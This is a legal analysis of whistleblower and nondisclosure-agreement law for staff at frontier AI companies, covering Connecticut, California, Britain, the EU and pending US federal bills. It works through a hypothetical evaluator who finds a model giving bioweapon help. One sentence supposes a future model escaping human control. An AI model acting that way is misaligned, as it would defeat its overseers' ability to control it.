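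### The notice and the internal channel

Since October 1, every frontier developer has had to notify its covered employees of their rights. As in California, the developer can post the notice in its workplaces or send it to each covered employee every year. The April bill would have required notice to all employees. Because the law requires it only for covered employees, a salesperson may never learn that subdivision (1) protects her too.

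These notices could be useful evidence. The act does not supply wording for the notices, so each company has to decide what rights section 2 gives. A company that tells its staff they may report catastrophic dangers without punishment will have trouble arguing in court later that section 2 only regulates the text of its contracts.

Large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027 to set up a channel through which covered employees can report catastrophic dangers anonymously. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that her information indicates such a danger. The ban on contract terms, however, requires reasonable cause, so, as in California, it does not protect an honest employee with poor evidence.

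At least quarterly, the company must share each report and its updates with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. It also exposes a document that may reveal its author to more readers. In a team of five, for example, a detailed description of an experiment can identify the person who ran it.

Connecticut's channel is only for reports of catastrophic dangers. California's also takes reports that a company has broken the state's frontier AI law, but Connecticut has no equivalent law. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 5 does not require developers to publish safety frameworks or report critical incidents. An engineer in Stamford who discovers that her company skipped a promised safety test may therefore have no Connecticut violation to report, unless the company also misled its customers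 or investors. She might still be able to tell a federal agency that the company broke California's law, because section 31-51m covers violations of "any state or federal law".

### Who can enforce section 2

Connecticut's Attorney General can sue a developer in the superior court in Hartford for up to $1,000 per violation. The act does not specify how to count violations. If a developer puts a forbidden clause in 2,000 contracts, the maximum penalty could be $1,000 if the standard form counts as one violation, or $2 million if each contract counts separately. If the state wins, it can also recover the cost of its investigation, expert witnesses and lawyers.

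The Attorney General can also ask for an injunction, which would probably help employees more than a penalty would. A court could order the company to stop using the clause and perhaps to notify everyone who had signed it. The order would stay in force during an appeal, so the company could not keep using the clause for years by appealing.

The April bill would have let the Commissioner of Consumer Protection impose penalties and write regulations to implement section 2. The final act does not expressly authorize anyone to write such regulations. Regulations could have settled whether a bare duty of silence is allowed, a question now left to a court or the legislature.

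It is unclear whether an employee can herself sue under section 2, which neither grants nor denies that right. Section 5, on AI companions, provides that nothing in it creates "a private right of action", and section 1, on AI subscriptions, had the same wording. An employee could argue that the legislature knew how to rule out private lawsuits and chose not to in section 2, whose remedies are "in addition to any other remedies" that the law provides.

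However, the difference has a simpler explanation. Sections 1 and 5 treat violations as unfair trade practices, and Connecticut's law on those normally lets private people sue, so the drafters had to exclude that right. Section 2 has no connection to that law, so there was no such right to exclude. Courts are also generally reluctant to create a right to sue when a statute doesn't mention one and gives enforcement to a public official. A court would probably agree with Davis Polk, which contrasts enforcement by Connecticut's Attorney General with the private right of action in California.

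An employee has other ways to use section 2. If the company sues her, she can argue that it is enforcing a forbidden contract. If it punishes her for reporting a crime to a public body, she can sue under section 31-51m. If it fires her for reporting a danger that breaks no law, she may have to rely on the courts' own rule against some dismissals that violate public policy. She would cite section 2 as evidence of that policy, but a judge would have to extend the rule to a new statute and might refuse.

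The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026), another act from the same session, repealed sections 1 and 33 of Public Act 26-15 but not section 2.

Attorney General William Tong has not made section 2 a public priority. Two weeks before it took effect, he published *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), an advisory on the state's new technology laws. The advisory accuses large technology companies of conduct they know to be "reckless and potentially catastrophic", but its list of new rights under Public Act 26-15 covers only chatbots and AI in employment. By early December 2026, there was no publicly known guidance on section 2 or case under it.

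## Which laws and bills declare such terms void outright?

British law voids a contract term to the extent that it purports to stop a protected disclosure. California's and Connecticut's acts have no such rule. European Union law gets close to the same result by making people immune from liability when they break a duty of secrecy to report a breach. The main whistleblower bill in the US Congress would stop AI companies from having workers sign away the new rights it would create against retaliation, but it would not clearly void a promise to keep quiet.

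### Britain's section 43J

Parliament created section 43J through the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*. The section voids a worker's promise to her employer not to make a protected disclosure, and she doesn't need a court order first. Under its second subsection, it applies to any agreement between a worker and an employer, "whether a worker's contract or not", so it covers separation agreements as well as the confidentiality agreements that bind Google DeepMind's staff in London.

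The *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects a worker's disclosure only if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing or danger. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, and danger to any individual's health or safety. If the safety engineer with the pathogen results worked in London, she would therefore not have to find a broken law or estimate the number of victims.

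She might have to argue about probability, because the act covers a danger that exists now or is "likely". In *Kraus v Penny*, a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A company could say that a one in twenty chance of an attack is too low to meet that test. She could answer that people are endangered as soon as a company exposes them to a serious risk, whether or not the attack is probable.

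The other conditions depend on whom she tells. If she tells her employer, there are none. She can also tell a lawyer "in the course of obtaining legal advice", and unlike the American trade secret immunity, this does not require her to suspect that anyone has broken the law. To go to a regulator, she has to choose one from an official list and reasonably believe that the problem falls within its remit and that what she says is substantially true. Finding the right regulator could be difficult, since Britain has none dedicated to AI.

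The act sets even stricter conditions for going to the press. She must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Normally, she must also have already raised the problem with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up if she did. The act drops this last requirement if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature", as it could well be if a model helps people make a pathogen. A tribunal would still consider whom she told, so she could defend a careful conversation with a journalist much more easily than a post that included the model's instructions.

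The 1998 act also required good faith, but Parliament removed that condition in 2013. A disclosure made in bad faith can now be protected, but a tribunal can reduce the worker's compensation.

Protect's *43J*, a guide from a British whistleblowing charity, warns that the section is "not a magic bullet" because so much depends on what is disclosed and to whom. A lifetime ban on criticism could be void when the engineer writes to her manager about the tests but binding when she posts about them on X. If she and the company disagree about whether a disclosure is protected, she may find out who was right only after making it.

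In England, an NDA can still help keep allegations out of the press. In *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), five employees had accused a senior executive of misconduct and settled their claims under NDAs. The Court of Appeal temporarily stopped a newspaper from publishing the allegations, even though the newspaper had not signed an NDA. The court applied the law of confidence, not section 43J, but it gave weight to the fact that the employees had taken independent legal advice and that the agreements let them report to the authorities. Allowing such reports can therefore help a company enforce the rest of its NDA. Two days after the ruling, a member of the House of Lords named the executive, Philip Green, in Parliament, which defeated the purpose of the injunction.

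Section 43J has two weaknesses that matter for equity. It applies to agreements with the employer, so a company could argue that it does not cover an equity plan run by a parent or holding company. It also voids only terms that "preclude" a disclosure, and a clause that cancels shares after a disclosure arguably punishes it without precluding it. Other parts of the act help with the second problem by forbidding an employer to subject a worker to a detriment for a protected disclosure. The Court of Appeal held in *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006) that this protection continues after the job ends.

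Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that in Britain, a new section 202A will void agreements that stop workers from making allegations about harassment or discrimination, no matter whom they want to tell. Certain agreements will be exempt, but the government has yet to define them. The section is due in 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements. A DeepMind researcher who signs a contract after that may find it easier to speak publicly about a manager who harassed her than about a dangerous model.

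### The European Union's directive

The EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, has separate rules for waivers and for secrecy. Under Article 24, a worker's rights and remedies "cannot be waived or limited by any agreement, policy, form or condition of employment". This includes arbitration agreements made before any dispute. Article 24 would do little about an ordinary NDA, because a promise of silence does not mention the worker's rights.

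Under Article 21, people who report as the directive requires "shall not be considered to have breached any restriction on disclosure of information" if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. If a company sues an engineer for breaking her NDA or revealing a trade secret, she can rely on her report to ask the court to dismiss the case. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking.

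In a lawsuit, this immunity protects a whistleblower nearly as well as voiding the term would, but because of the necessity test, it may not cover everything a careless whistleblower discloses. If three pages of test results show the breach and an engineer sends the regulator the company's whole archive of evaluations, she might be immune for the three pages but liable for some of the rest.

The directive covers contractors, former workers, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers, so it includes many of the data labellers and outside testers whom California leaves out. It also protects a worker who goes public after reporting to the authorities, if they have not taken appropriate action in time. She can go public without reporting first if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

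However, the directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends that protection to reports about breaches of the act from August 2, 2026. Before then, someone reporting a problem with an AI model had to connect it to a field the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

Article 87 matters because the AI Act makes it illegal to neglect some dangers. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must test them, assess and mitigate the serious risks they create, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. If an engineer in Paris finds that her company released a model while ignoring its results on pathogen tests, she can probably report an infringement. In most of the United States, the same conduct might not be illegal.

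An engineer has no infringement to report if her company did everything the AI Act requires and she simply thinks the remaining risk is too high. The act does not apply to systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which excludes some of the work that DeepMind's staff have objected to. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though how far this exemption covers a model that a company uses only internally is debatable.

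In a doubtful case, an engineer can also point to the directive's definition of a breach, which includes conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. That might cover a company that designed its safety tests so that no model could fail them.

Member states can also give more protection than the directive requires. French law covers reports of a threat or harm to the general interest. Irish law covers reports of dangers to health or safety, and it voids terms that restrict protected disclosures. An AI company's staff in Dublin can therefore have more protection than the directive alone provides.

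### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked OpenAI for its exit agreements in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect more people than California's law. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety, and sets no threshold for the employer's revenue or computing power. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, credit a later version with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 text already does so.

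The bill's definition of "employer" may still leave a gap for contractors, because it covers only someone who pays the covered individual to work for them. If a staffing company pays a data labeller to test OpenAI's models, the staffing company is clearly her employer, but OpenAI could argue that it is not. If she wrote to a regulator, the bill would protect her from the staffing company but perhaps not from OpenAI.

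A worker can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes can deal with the problem. The list does not include the press. It does allow her to write to her senator, which California's law leaves unclear.

The bill covers reports of a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The person reporting needs only a reasonable belief that the report describes one of these.

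Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers, and that courts have not required those dangers to be catastrophic. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that staff shortages endangered the public. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that her warning about reduced traffic patrols on a parkway qualified, after considering how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. By that standard, the nerve-agent tester whose colleagues expected 45 victims in each attack would have a strong case, although she falls below California's threshold. A researcher who fears that a future model will escape human control would have a weaker case.

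Because of the words "failure to appropriately respond", the bill protects a report that the company has handled a danger badly, but not a report of the danger alone. If the engineer gets her pathogen results on Monday and writes to the FBI on Tuesday, before telling anyone at the company, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. She would be safer if she first told her manager and gave the company a short time to act, although that could also give it time to prepare a case against her.

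The bill also does not protect employees who report only that a company ignored its own safety rules. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, recommends adding this protection, citing reports that OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o in 2024. California covers some of these cases because a large developer that skips a test promised in its published framework breaks state law. The federal bill does not count a breach of state law as a violation, so to be protected under it, an engineer who reports the skipped test would have to show that skipping it was also a bad response to a specific danger.

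### What a worker could win

A company could not fire, demote, threaten or blacklist a worker for making a protected report, or otherwise discriminate against her in the terms of her "employment or post-employment". The word "post-employment" would help people who have left. If a company cancelled a former researcher's vested units because she had written to Congress, she could argue that this was discrimination in her post-employment terms.

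She would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department took more than 180 days to reach a final decision, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof would shift to the company much as it does in California.

If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including her lawyers' fees. If she had lost $200,000 in salary, she would receive $400,000 before interest. She could probably claim lost equity as compensation, but the bill does not mention equity and might not double it.

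Under the bill, a worker must complain to the Department of Labor before she can sue. The complaint goes through an existing procedure for airline workers, which gives them 90 days to file. Unless Congress changed the wording, a worker who waited four months after losing her job might be too late. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims, but the bill applies that limit to the lawsuit, along with a three-year limit that runs from when the worker learns the relevant facts.

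### A waiver or a gag?

Section 3(c), the bill's only rule about contracts, keeps the worker's new rights and remedies from being "waived or altered by any contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". That covers any agreement requiring a worker to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief. Under the bill, a company could not use its standard arbitration clause to keep an engineer's retaliation claim out of court, though it might be able to in California.

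Section 3(c) does not declare void an ordinary nondisclosure clause, such as "Employee shall not disclose Confidential Information to any third party," because the clause does not waive a retaliation claim or send one to arbitration. If an engineer signed it and then wrote to the FBI, the consequences would depend on how the company responded.

If the company fired her for breaking the NDA, the bill would very probably protect her. The company might argue that the bill covers only a "lawful act" and that breaching a contract is not lawful. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because it would let every employer write its own exception to the bill, and under section 3(c) a contract cannot alter the rights the bill gives.

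If the company sued her for damages after she had left, the result would be less certain. She could argue that the lawsuit discriminated against her in the terms that apply after employment, and that enforcing the NDA would alter her rights. The company could answer that it was treating her like anyone else who broke the agreement. Her argument seems stronger, but a worker deciding whether to report would have to predict how a court would apply a new statute.

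A company that kept the gag clause in its contracts but did nothing else would not clearly break the law. The bill forbids retaliation but does not forbid writing suppressive terms, and it gives no agency the power to fine a company for its standard contract. An engineer who read the clause, believed it was binding and stayed silent would have no claim.

This result is surprising for a bill that its sponsors present as a response to gag clauses. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) blames restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for a "chilling effect" on reports to the government. Congress could fix the problem by adding a sentence like section 43J that voids any agreement to the extent that it would prevent a disclosure the bill protects. If Congress also wanted companies to remove such terms from their contracts,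 it could add a ban like the SEC's and give someone the power to enforce it.

### Where the bill stands

The bill is before the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley publicised a letter from 22 groups asking the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on whether to start debating the defence bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

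In late September Grassley sought unanimous consent for the bill, a procedure that allows quick passage if no senator objects. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on November 5. It might yet pass as part of the defence bill, since *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still trying to add other technology provisions to that bill in November.

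If neither route works, the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but this need not hurt the bill's chances because it has sponsors from both parties. Reintroducing it would also give Congress a chance to rewrite section 3(c).

### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, but unlike California's law, it does not ban contracts that suppress disclosures. AI workers in New York would rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which forbids retaliation against employees, former employees and some contractors. Section 740 protects reports of lawbreaking and of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety," but it does not void NDAs.

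Illinois's SB 315 mainly covers safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, so a worker worried about her contract would probably look first to older laws. The state's general whistleblower statute protects reports of substantial and specific dangers. Its Workplace Transparency Act voids terms that an employer imposes as a condition of employment if they prevent truthful statements about unlawful employment practices. Like California's Silenced No More Act, it would help an engineer who wants to describe illegal treatment at work much more than one who wants to describe a dangerous model.

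### Would federal law displace state law?

Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law, so an engineer in San Francisco could use it together with California's section 1107.1. Other proposals in Congress could weaken state protections.

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its table of contents lists a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation and another on the "federalization" of state laws about developing models. The draft would have displaced those laws for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Sayidali and colleagues give the whistleblower section qualified praise and include it among the proposals that would bar companies from requiring arbitration agreements before a dispute arises.

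The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, which was waiting for a committee hearing in September. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December. His office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists risk frameworks, audits and incident reports among the act's requirements but does not mention whistleblowers. Obernolte also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, so he may expect that bill to protect them.

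Section 9 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office told Saxena that the Act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

California's ban on suppressive contracts would probably survive the bill. The section on transparency concerns disclosures "by a developer", and an engineer who writes to the Attorney General against her employer's wishes is not speaking for the developer. The other two areas do not include employment contracts either. The bill protects state laws that apply generally, but that exception would not cover section 1107.1, which applies only to frontier developers, so a company could still argue that the ban is really a transparency rule.

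The FRONTIER Act could weaken section 1107.1 indirectly even if the ban survived, because the section protects reports that a developer has broken California's transparency law. If Congress displaced the duty to follow a published safety framework, an engineer whose company skipped a promised test might no longer have a breach of that law to report. She could instead rely on section 1102.5 to report a breach of the federal act, but to report a danger that broke no law, she would still need to meet California's threshold for catastrophic risk.

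## What may an AI company still forbid its employees to say?

In most of the United States, an AI company can forbid its employees from warning the press about a dangerous but legal model, but in California it cannot stop its safety staff from giving the same warning to the state Attorney General. A hypothetical case shows what companies can forbid and where the law is uncertain.

### The evaluator's agreement

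A large frontier developer employs an evaluator to test its models for biological risks. In October 2026, after two years at the company, she signed a new agreement with four terms:

- "Employee shall not disclose Confidential Information to any third party."
- "Employee shall not criticise the Company to anyone."
- "Employee shall give the Company ten days' notice before contacting any government authority."
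- "Upon any breach, Employee forfeits all vested equity."

In December, her tests convince her that a new model gives expert help with a biological weapon, help that no website or textbook provides. Her colleagues estimate that one attack could kill several hundred people. The company plans to release the model in a week, before the ten days' notice would run out. She knows of no law that the company has broken.

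In the table, "protected" means the company cannot legally punish her for the disclosure. The London column uses a British regulator in place of a federal agency.

| She tells | San Francisco | Connecticut | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her superior | Protected. The company can't enforce the criticism or forfeiture terms against her. Confidence: high. | Probably protected from dismissal. The forfeiture term is probably unlawful, but the criticism term may stand. Confidence: medium. | Protected. The criticism term is void to that extent. Confidence: high. |
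| The state attorney general | Protected. The company can't enforce the secrecy, criticism or forfeiture terms. Confidence: high, but medium for the notice term. | Probably protected from dismissal. The forfeiture term is probably unlawful, but the secrecy and notice terms may stand. Confidence: medium. | Protected only under the strict rules for wider disclosures. The terms are void only if she meets them. Confidence: low. |
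| A federal agency | Protected, with the same effect on the terms as a letter to the Attorney General. Confidence: high. | The same as for the state attorney general. Confidence: medium. | Protected if the regulator is on the official list and the danger is within its remit. The terms are then void to that extent. Confidence: medium. |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected. The terms stand unless the company authorised the contact. Confidence: high. | Possibly protected from dismissal. The secrecy term probably stands. Confidence: low. | Protected if the company's own procedure allows it. Otherwise the strict rules apply, and the terms may stand. Confidence: medium. |
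| A journalist | Not protected. The terms stand unless a court finds them contrary to public policy. Confidence: fairly high. | Possibly protected from dismissal. The secrecy term probably stands. Confidence: low. | Protected only under the strict rules. The terms are void only if she meets them. Confidence: low. |

The answers are clearest for San Francisco because section 1107.1 lists who may receive a report. The main doubt is whether the notice term "prevents" a report, but it probably does here because the employee's warning would arrive after the release. A letter to a federal agency might be protected but achieve little because, according to LawAI, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

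### Connecticut's free speech statute

The evaluator's best claim in Connecticut comes from a statute much older than the state's AI law. Section 31-51q, available on FindLaw, makes an employer liable for damages, including punitive damages, if it disciplines or fires an employee, or threatens to, for exercising her constitutional right to free speech. Constitutional speech rights normally limit only governments, and CT Lawyer's *Connecticut General Statutes § 31-51q at 40* (2023) describes Connecticut as nearly alone in extending them so broadly to private workplaces.

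Connecticut's constitution protects more of what employees say as part of their jobs than the First Amendment does. This matters for the evaluator, whose job is to report dangers. The First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties, and Connecticut's courts apply the same limit to private employees who invoke the First Amendment.

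In *Richard Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors, LLC, et al* (2015), the head of a company's property valuation unit told managers that some valuations were wrong and that they should inform investors. He later lost his job. The Connecticut Supreme Court held that section 31-51q can protect speech that is part of a private employee's job if it concerns serious wrongdoing or "threats to health and safety", but not if it is merely a disagreement about policy.

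A warning about a biological weapon should easily qualify. According to CT Lawyer, lower courts have accepted complaints about far smaller hazards, including unlicensed water heater installations. These courts have sometimes rejected complaints about a single patient or incident, but the danger from a model that the company is about to release to the public is much wider.

The statute does not protect speech that substantially or materially interferes with the employee's work or her working relationship with her employer. Sending secret test results to a journalist could easily do that. The Connecticut Supreme Court gave a letter to the editor as an example of speech that can be protected, but a letter calling a model unsafe is easier to defend than one that includes secret test results. The statute covers only discipline and dismissal, so a company that could not fire her for talking to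 a journalist might still be able to sue her for breach of contract.

But it may help her keep her equity. Judges disagree about what counts as discipline. One required an act that takes something from the employee, while another counted any material harm meant to punish or deter the employee. Cancelling the evaluator's vested equity while she still worked there would meet both definitions. Since 2022 the statute has also covered threats of discipline, and CT Lawyer says a badly worded handbook might count as one. If so, the forfeiture term might also be an unlawful threat.

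### Britain's rules on outsiders

In London, the Health and Safety Executive is probably the evaluator's best choice of regulator. It is on the official list, and its remit includes dangers that work poses to the public. She might still have to argue that this covers releasing an AI model.

British law is also more favourable to a worker who tells an outside evaluator. If she tells an outsider under a procedure that her employer has authorised, section 43C(2) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* treats her as having told her employer, which is the easiest kind of disclosure to protect. If the company's whistleblowing policy named METR, for example, she could tell METR without meeting the conditions for talking to the press. A contract that merely let METR test the model would probably not be such a procedure.

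If she wrote to California's Attorney General from London, she would have to meet the same conditions as if she wrote to a newspaper. But a tribunal would probably find it more reasonable to tell a law enforcement official than a reporter.

Section 43J might not cover the forfeiture term if the company's American parent runs the equity plan. Section 203 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids a provision in any agreement, not only one with the employer, so far as it purports to exclude or limit the operation of the act. The evaluator could argue that a term making her forfeit equity for a protected disclosure does that. The company would answer that she remains free to disclose and to bring a claim.

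### Changing one fact

A freelance evaluator whom the company pays directly may be protected by California's section 1107.1. The section covers only employees, but the state presumes that a paid worker is an employee. That presumption, set out in *AB 2257*, applies throughout the Labor Code, including section 1107.1. To overcome it, the company would have to prove that it does not control her work, that the work is outside its usual business and that she has an independent business of her own. An AI developer would have trouble proving the second condition, because testing models is part of developing them. It could reply that one of *AB 2257*'s exemptions applies, or that the legislature deliberately removed contractors from the bill that created section 1107.1.

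If she instead works for a separate testing firm, section 1107.1 does not protect her, because her employer is not a frontier developer. Connecticut's protections for employees probably do not cover a genuine freelancer either. Britain protects agency workers and many freelancers, though usually not someone who runs her own consultancy and has the company as a client.

If she has already left the company, she is much better off in London than in San Francisco or Connecticut. British law counts a former worker as a worker, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) that the law can protect a disclosure made after the job has ended. In San Francisco she would have to persuade a court that "covered employee" includes someone who was covered when she signed. She is least protected in Connecticut, because section 31-51q may not apply to the penalties a company can still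 impose on a former employee.

Working on a product team would weaken her protection most in San Francisco and would not change it in London. In San Francisco she would probably not be a covered employee, so she could not safely report a danger that breaks no law. She could pass the results to a covered colleague on the safety team, who could then write to the Attorney General. In Connecticut she would lose whatever protection Public Act 26-15 gives covered employees, but section 31-51q might protect her more broadly than before, because testing models would not be her job. She could therefore speak as an ordinary citizen on any matter of public concern, subject to the company's interests.

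In the last variation, the expected death toll is 40 instead of several hundred. Those deaths alone would fall below the threshold in both states' AI laws, but the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* also counts serious injuries toward the total of more than 50. A biological attack that killed 40 people would probably make many others gravely ill. If her colleagues expected 11 such survivors, and a court accepted severe illness as serious injury, she would meet the threshold. She should therefore record the expected injuries as well as the deaths. Neither section 31-51q nor British law sets a minimum number of victims.

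### The right to warn the public

The evaluator has the same evidence in every row of the table, but her protection mostly weakens as she goes from telling superiors and officials to telling outsiders. Legislatures prefer that employees report to officials, who can investigate a report without publishing it and may have the power to act on it. A journalist might publish a secret, which can't be undone. This preference causes difficulty when officials lack the power to stop a release, or when employees can safely complain only to the company.

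The signers of the June 2024 open letter, Right to Warn, wanted companies to address this problem. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked advanced AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
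2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

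The signers argued that companies know far more than outsiders about their models' dangers, but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and no duty to share this knowledge with civil society. They said that current and former employees would be among the few people who could hold the companies accountable until governments could oversee them effectively. California's transparency law has since weakened part of this argument.

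The fourth request is the most controversial. The signers accepted that employees should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

In San Francisco, the evaluator would still have no process that meets the letter's standard. She could use her company's anonymous channel and the state Attorney General's hotline, but no law would protect her for reporting to an independent organisation. The company only has to share internal reports with its directors once a quarter, which may be far too late to stop a release next week. Under the fourth request, she could therefore tell a journalist what her tests found.

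A company could fairly object that this lets each employee decide for herself whether the official process is adequate. An employee who was merely impatient, or who had misread her results, could publish secrets without good reason. British law partly addresses this objection by letting a tribunal decide afterwards whether going public was reasonable, so the employee bears the risk of having judged wrongly.

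The third request is easier to grant because it does not require companies to reveal trade secrets. The evaluator could say publicly that she considers the model unsafe to release, without describing the tests. But such a warning might persuade few people. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) points out that the signers' public allegations contained little detail. In the New York Times, one organiser's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggests that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Readers could not easily tell whether the signers were withholding evidence or had none.

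### The case for confidentiality

Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or permission, and may be able to retrain it to comply with dangerous requests. An employee who leaked the weights to prove that a model was dangerous could cause the harm she feared. Employees can almost always warn of a danger without releasing the weights. For example, an employee who tested the model can describe her results to an official, who can then ask the company for access.

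Companies also need to keep trade secrets such as training methods from competitors, as Bullock and Arnold accept. This justifies limiting who may receive a report, but not keeping reports from the government. Officials routinely handle commercial secrets. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 requires the state's annual report on safety incidents to leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

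Dangerous technical information is harder to handle because it can also be the evidence. The model's answers about the weapon would show a journalist that the evaluator was right, but publishing them could help someone build it. She could leave them out and report only that the model failed its test, but even that might encourage criminals to try the model once it was public. They could not use it before the release, so a warning then is safer than one afterward, provided it stops the release or makes the company fix the problem.

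The remaining argument is about candour inside the company. Evaluators need to be able to write "this could kill thousands" in a first draft and change their minds after a colleague finds a mistake. If they expect drafts to appear in a newspaper, they may write more cautiously or not at all. This problem exists even when the only possible outside reader is a regulator, as Google's training on what to leave out of emails illustrates.

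But silencing employees can harm internal debate too. The Connecticut Supreme Court observed that a law protecting only complaints made outside the workplace gives employees a reason to go outside first. Protecting the evaluator when she tells her manager gives the company a chance to correct her or fix the model before anyone else hears about it.

These arguments support the secrecy term in her agreement, as long as it has an exception for protected reports. They give much weaker support to the other three terms. She can criticise the company without revealing anything confidential, and advance notice does little to protect secrets that she may lawfully give to the authorities anyway. A company could reasonably impose some penalty for leaking weights, but this forfeiture term applies just as much to mild public criticism.

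### A model carve-out

A company could remove most of the conflict by deleting the notice and criticism terms and adding a paragraph like this to the agreement:

> You may report a possible violation of law, or anything you reasonably believe to be a danger to public health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. You may report to any government authority or legislator, to anyone at the Company, to your lawyer, and to any other person if the law protects your report to them. You may do this during or after your work for us, without telling us or asking for our consent, and you may include relevant confidential information. We and our affiliates will not dismiss, discipline or sue you, or cancel, withhold, buy back or restrict the sale of your equity, because of such a report. You may keep any award that an authority pays you. You may discuss your pay, your working conditions and unlawful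 acts in the workplace with anyone. This paragraph overrides every other agreement, policy and equity plan of the Company and its affiliates, and you may show it to anyone.

The words "a possible violation" follow the SEC's rule and also fit Connecticut's section 31-51m, which does not require a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law. For dangers, the words "reasonably believe" are close to the standard in both California and Britain. The paragraph sets no minimum number of victims, so an employee can rely on it without estimating casualties.

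"Any government authority or legislator" covers the Attorney General, federal agencies and British regulators, and it removes the doubt about members of Congress. "Anyone at the Company" means employees need not work out which colleagues have authority to investigate. "Any other person if the law protects your report to them" mainly covers disclosures to the press in Britain. Few employees could apply that phrase without a lawyer, so it should only supplement the plain list before it. A company willing to go further could name an outside evaluator in the clause, which in London might also make section 43C(2) apply.

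"During or after your work for us" makes clear that former employees are covered, which the American AI laws leave open. "Without telling us or asking our consent" rules out the kind of notice term that the SEC objected to at BlueLinx. Without the permission to include "relevant confidential information", a company could accept that an employee may report a danger but sue her for attaching the evidence. Model weights would rarely be relevant. The company could also ask employees to agree on a secure method with the authority before sending it weapon instructions, but it should not require this, because a requirement could delay or block a protected report.

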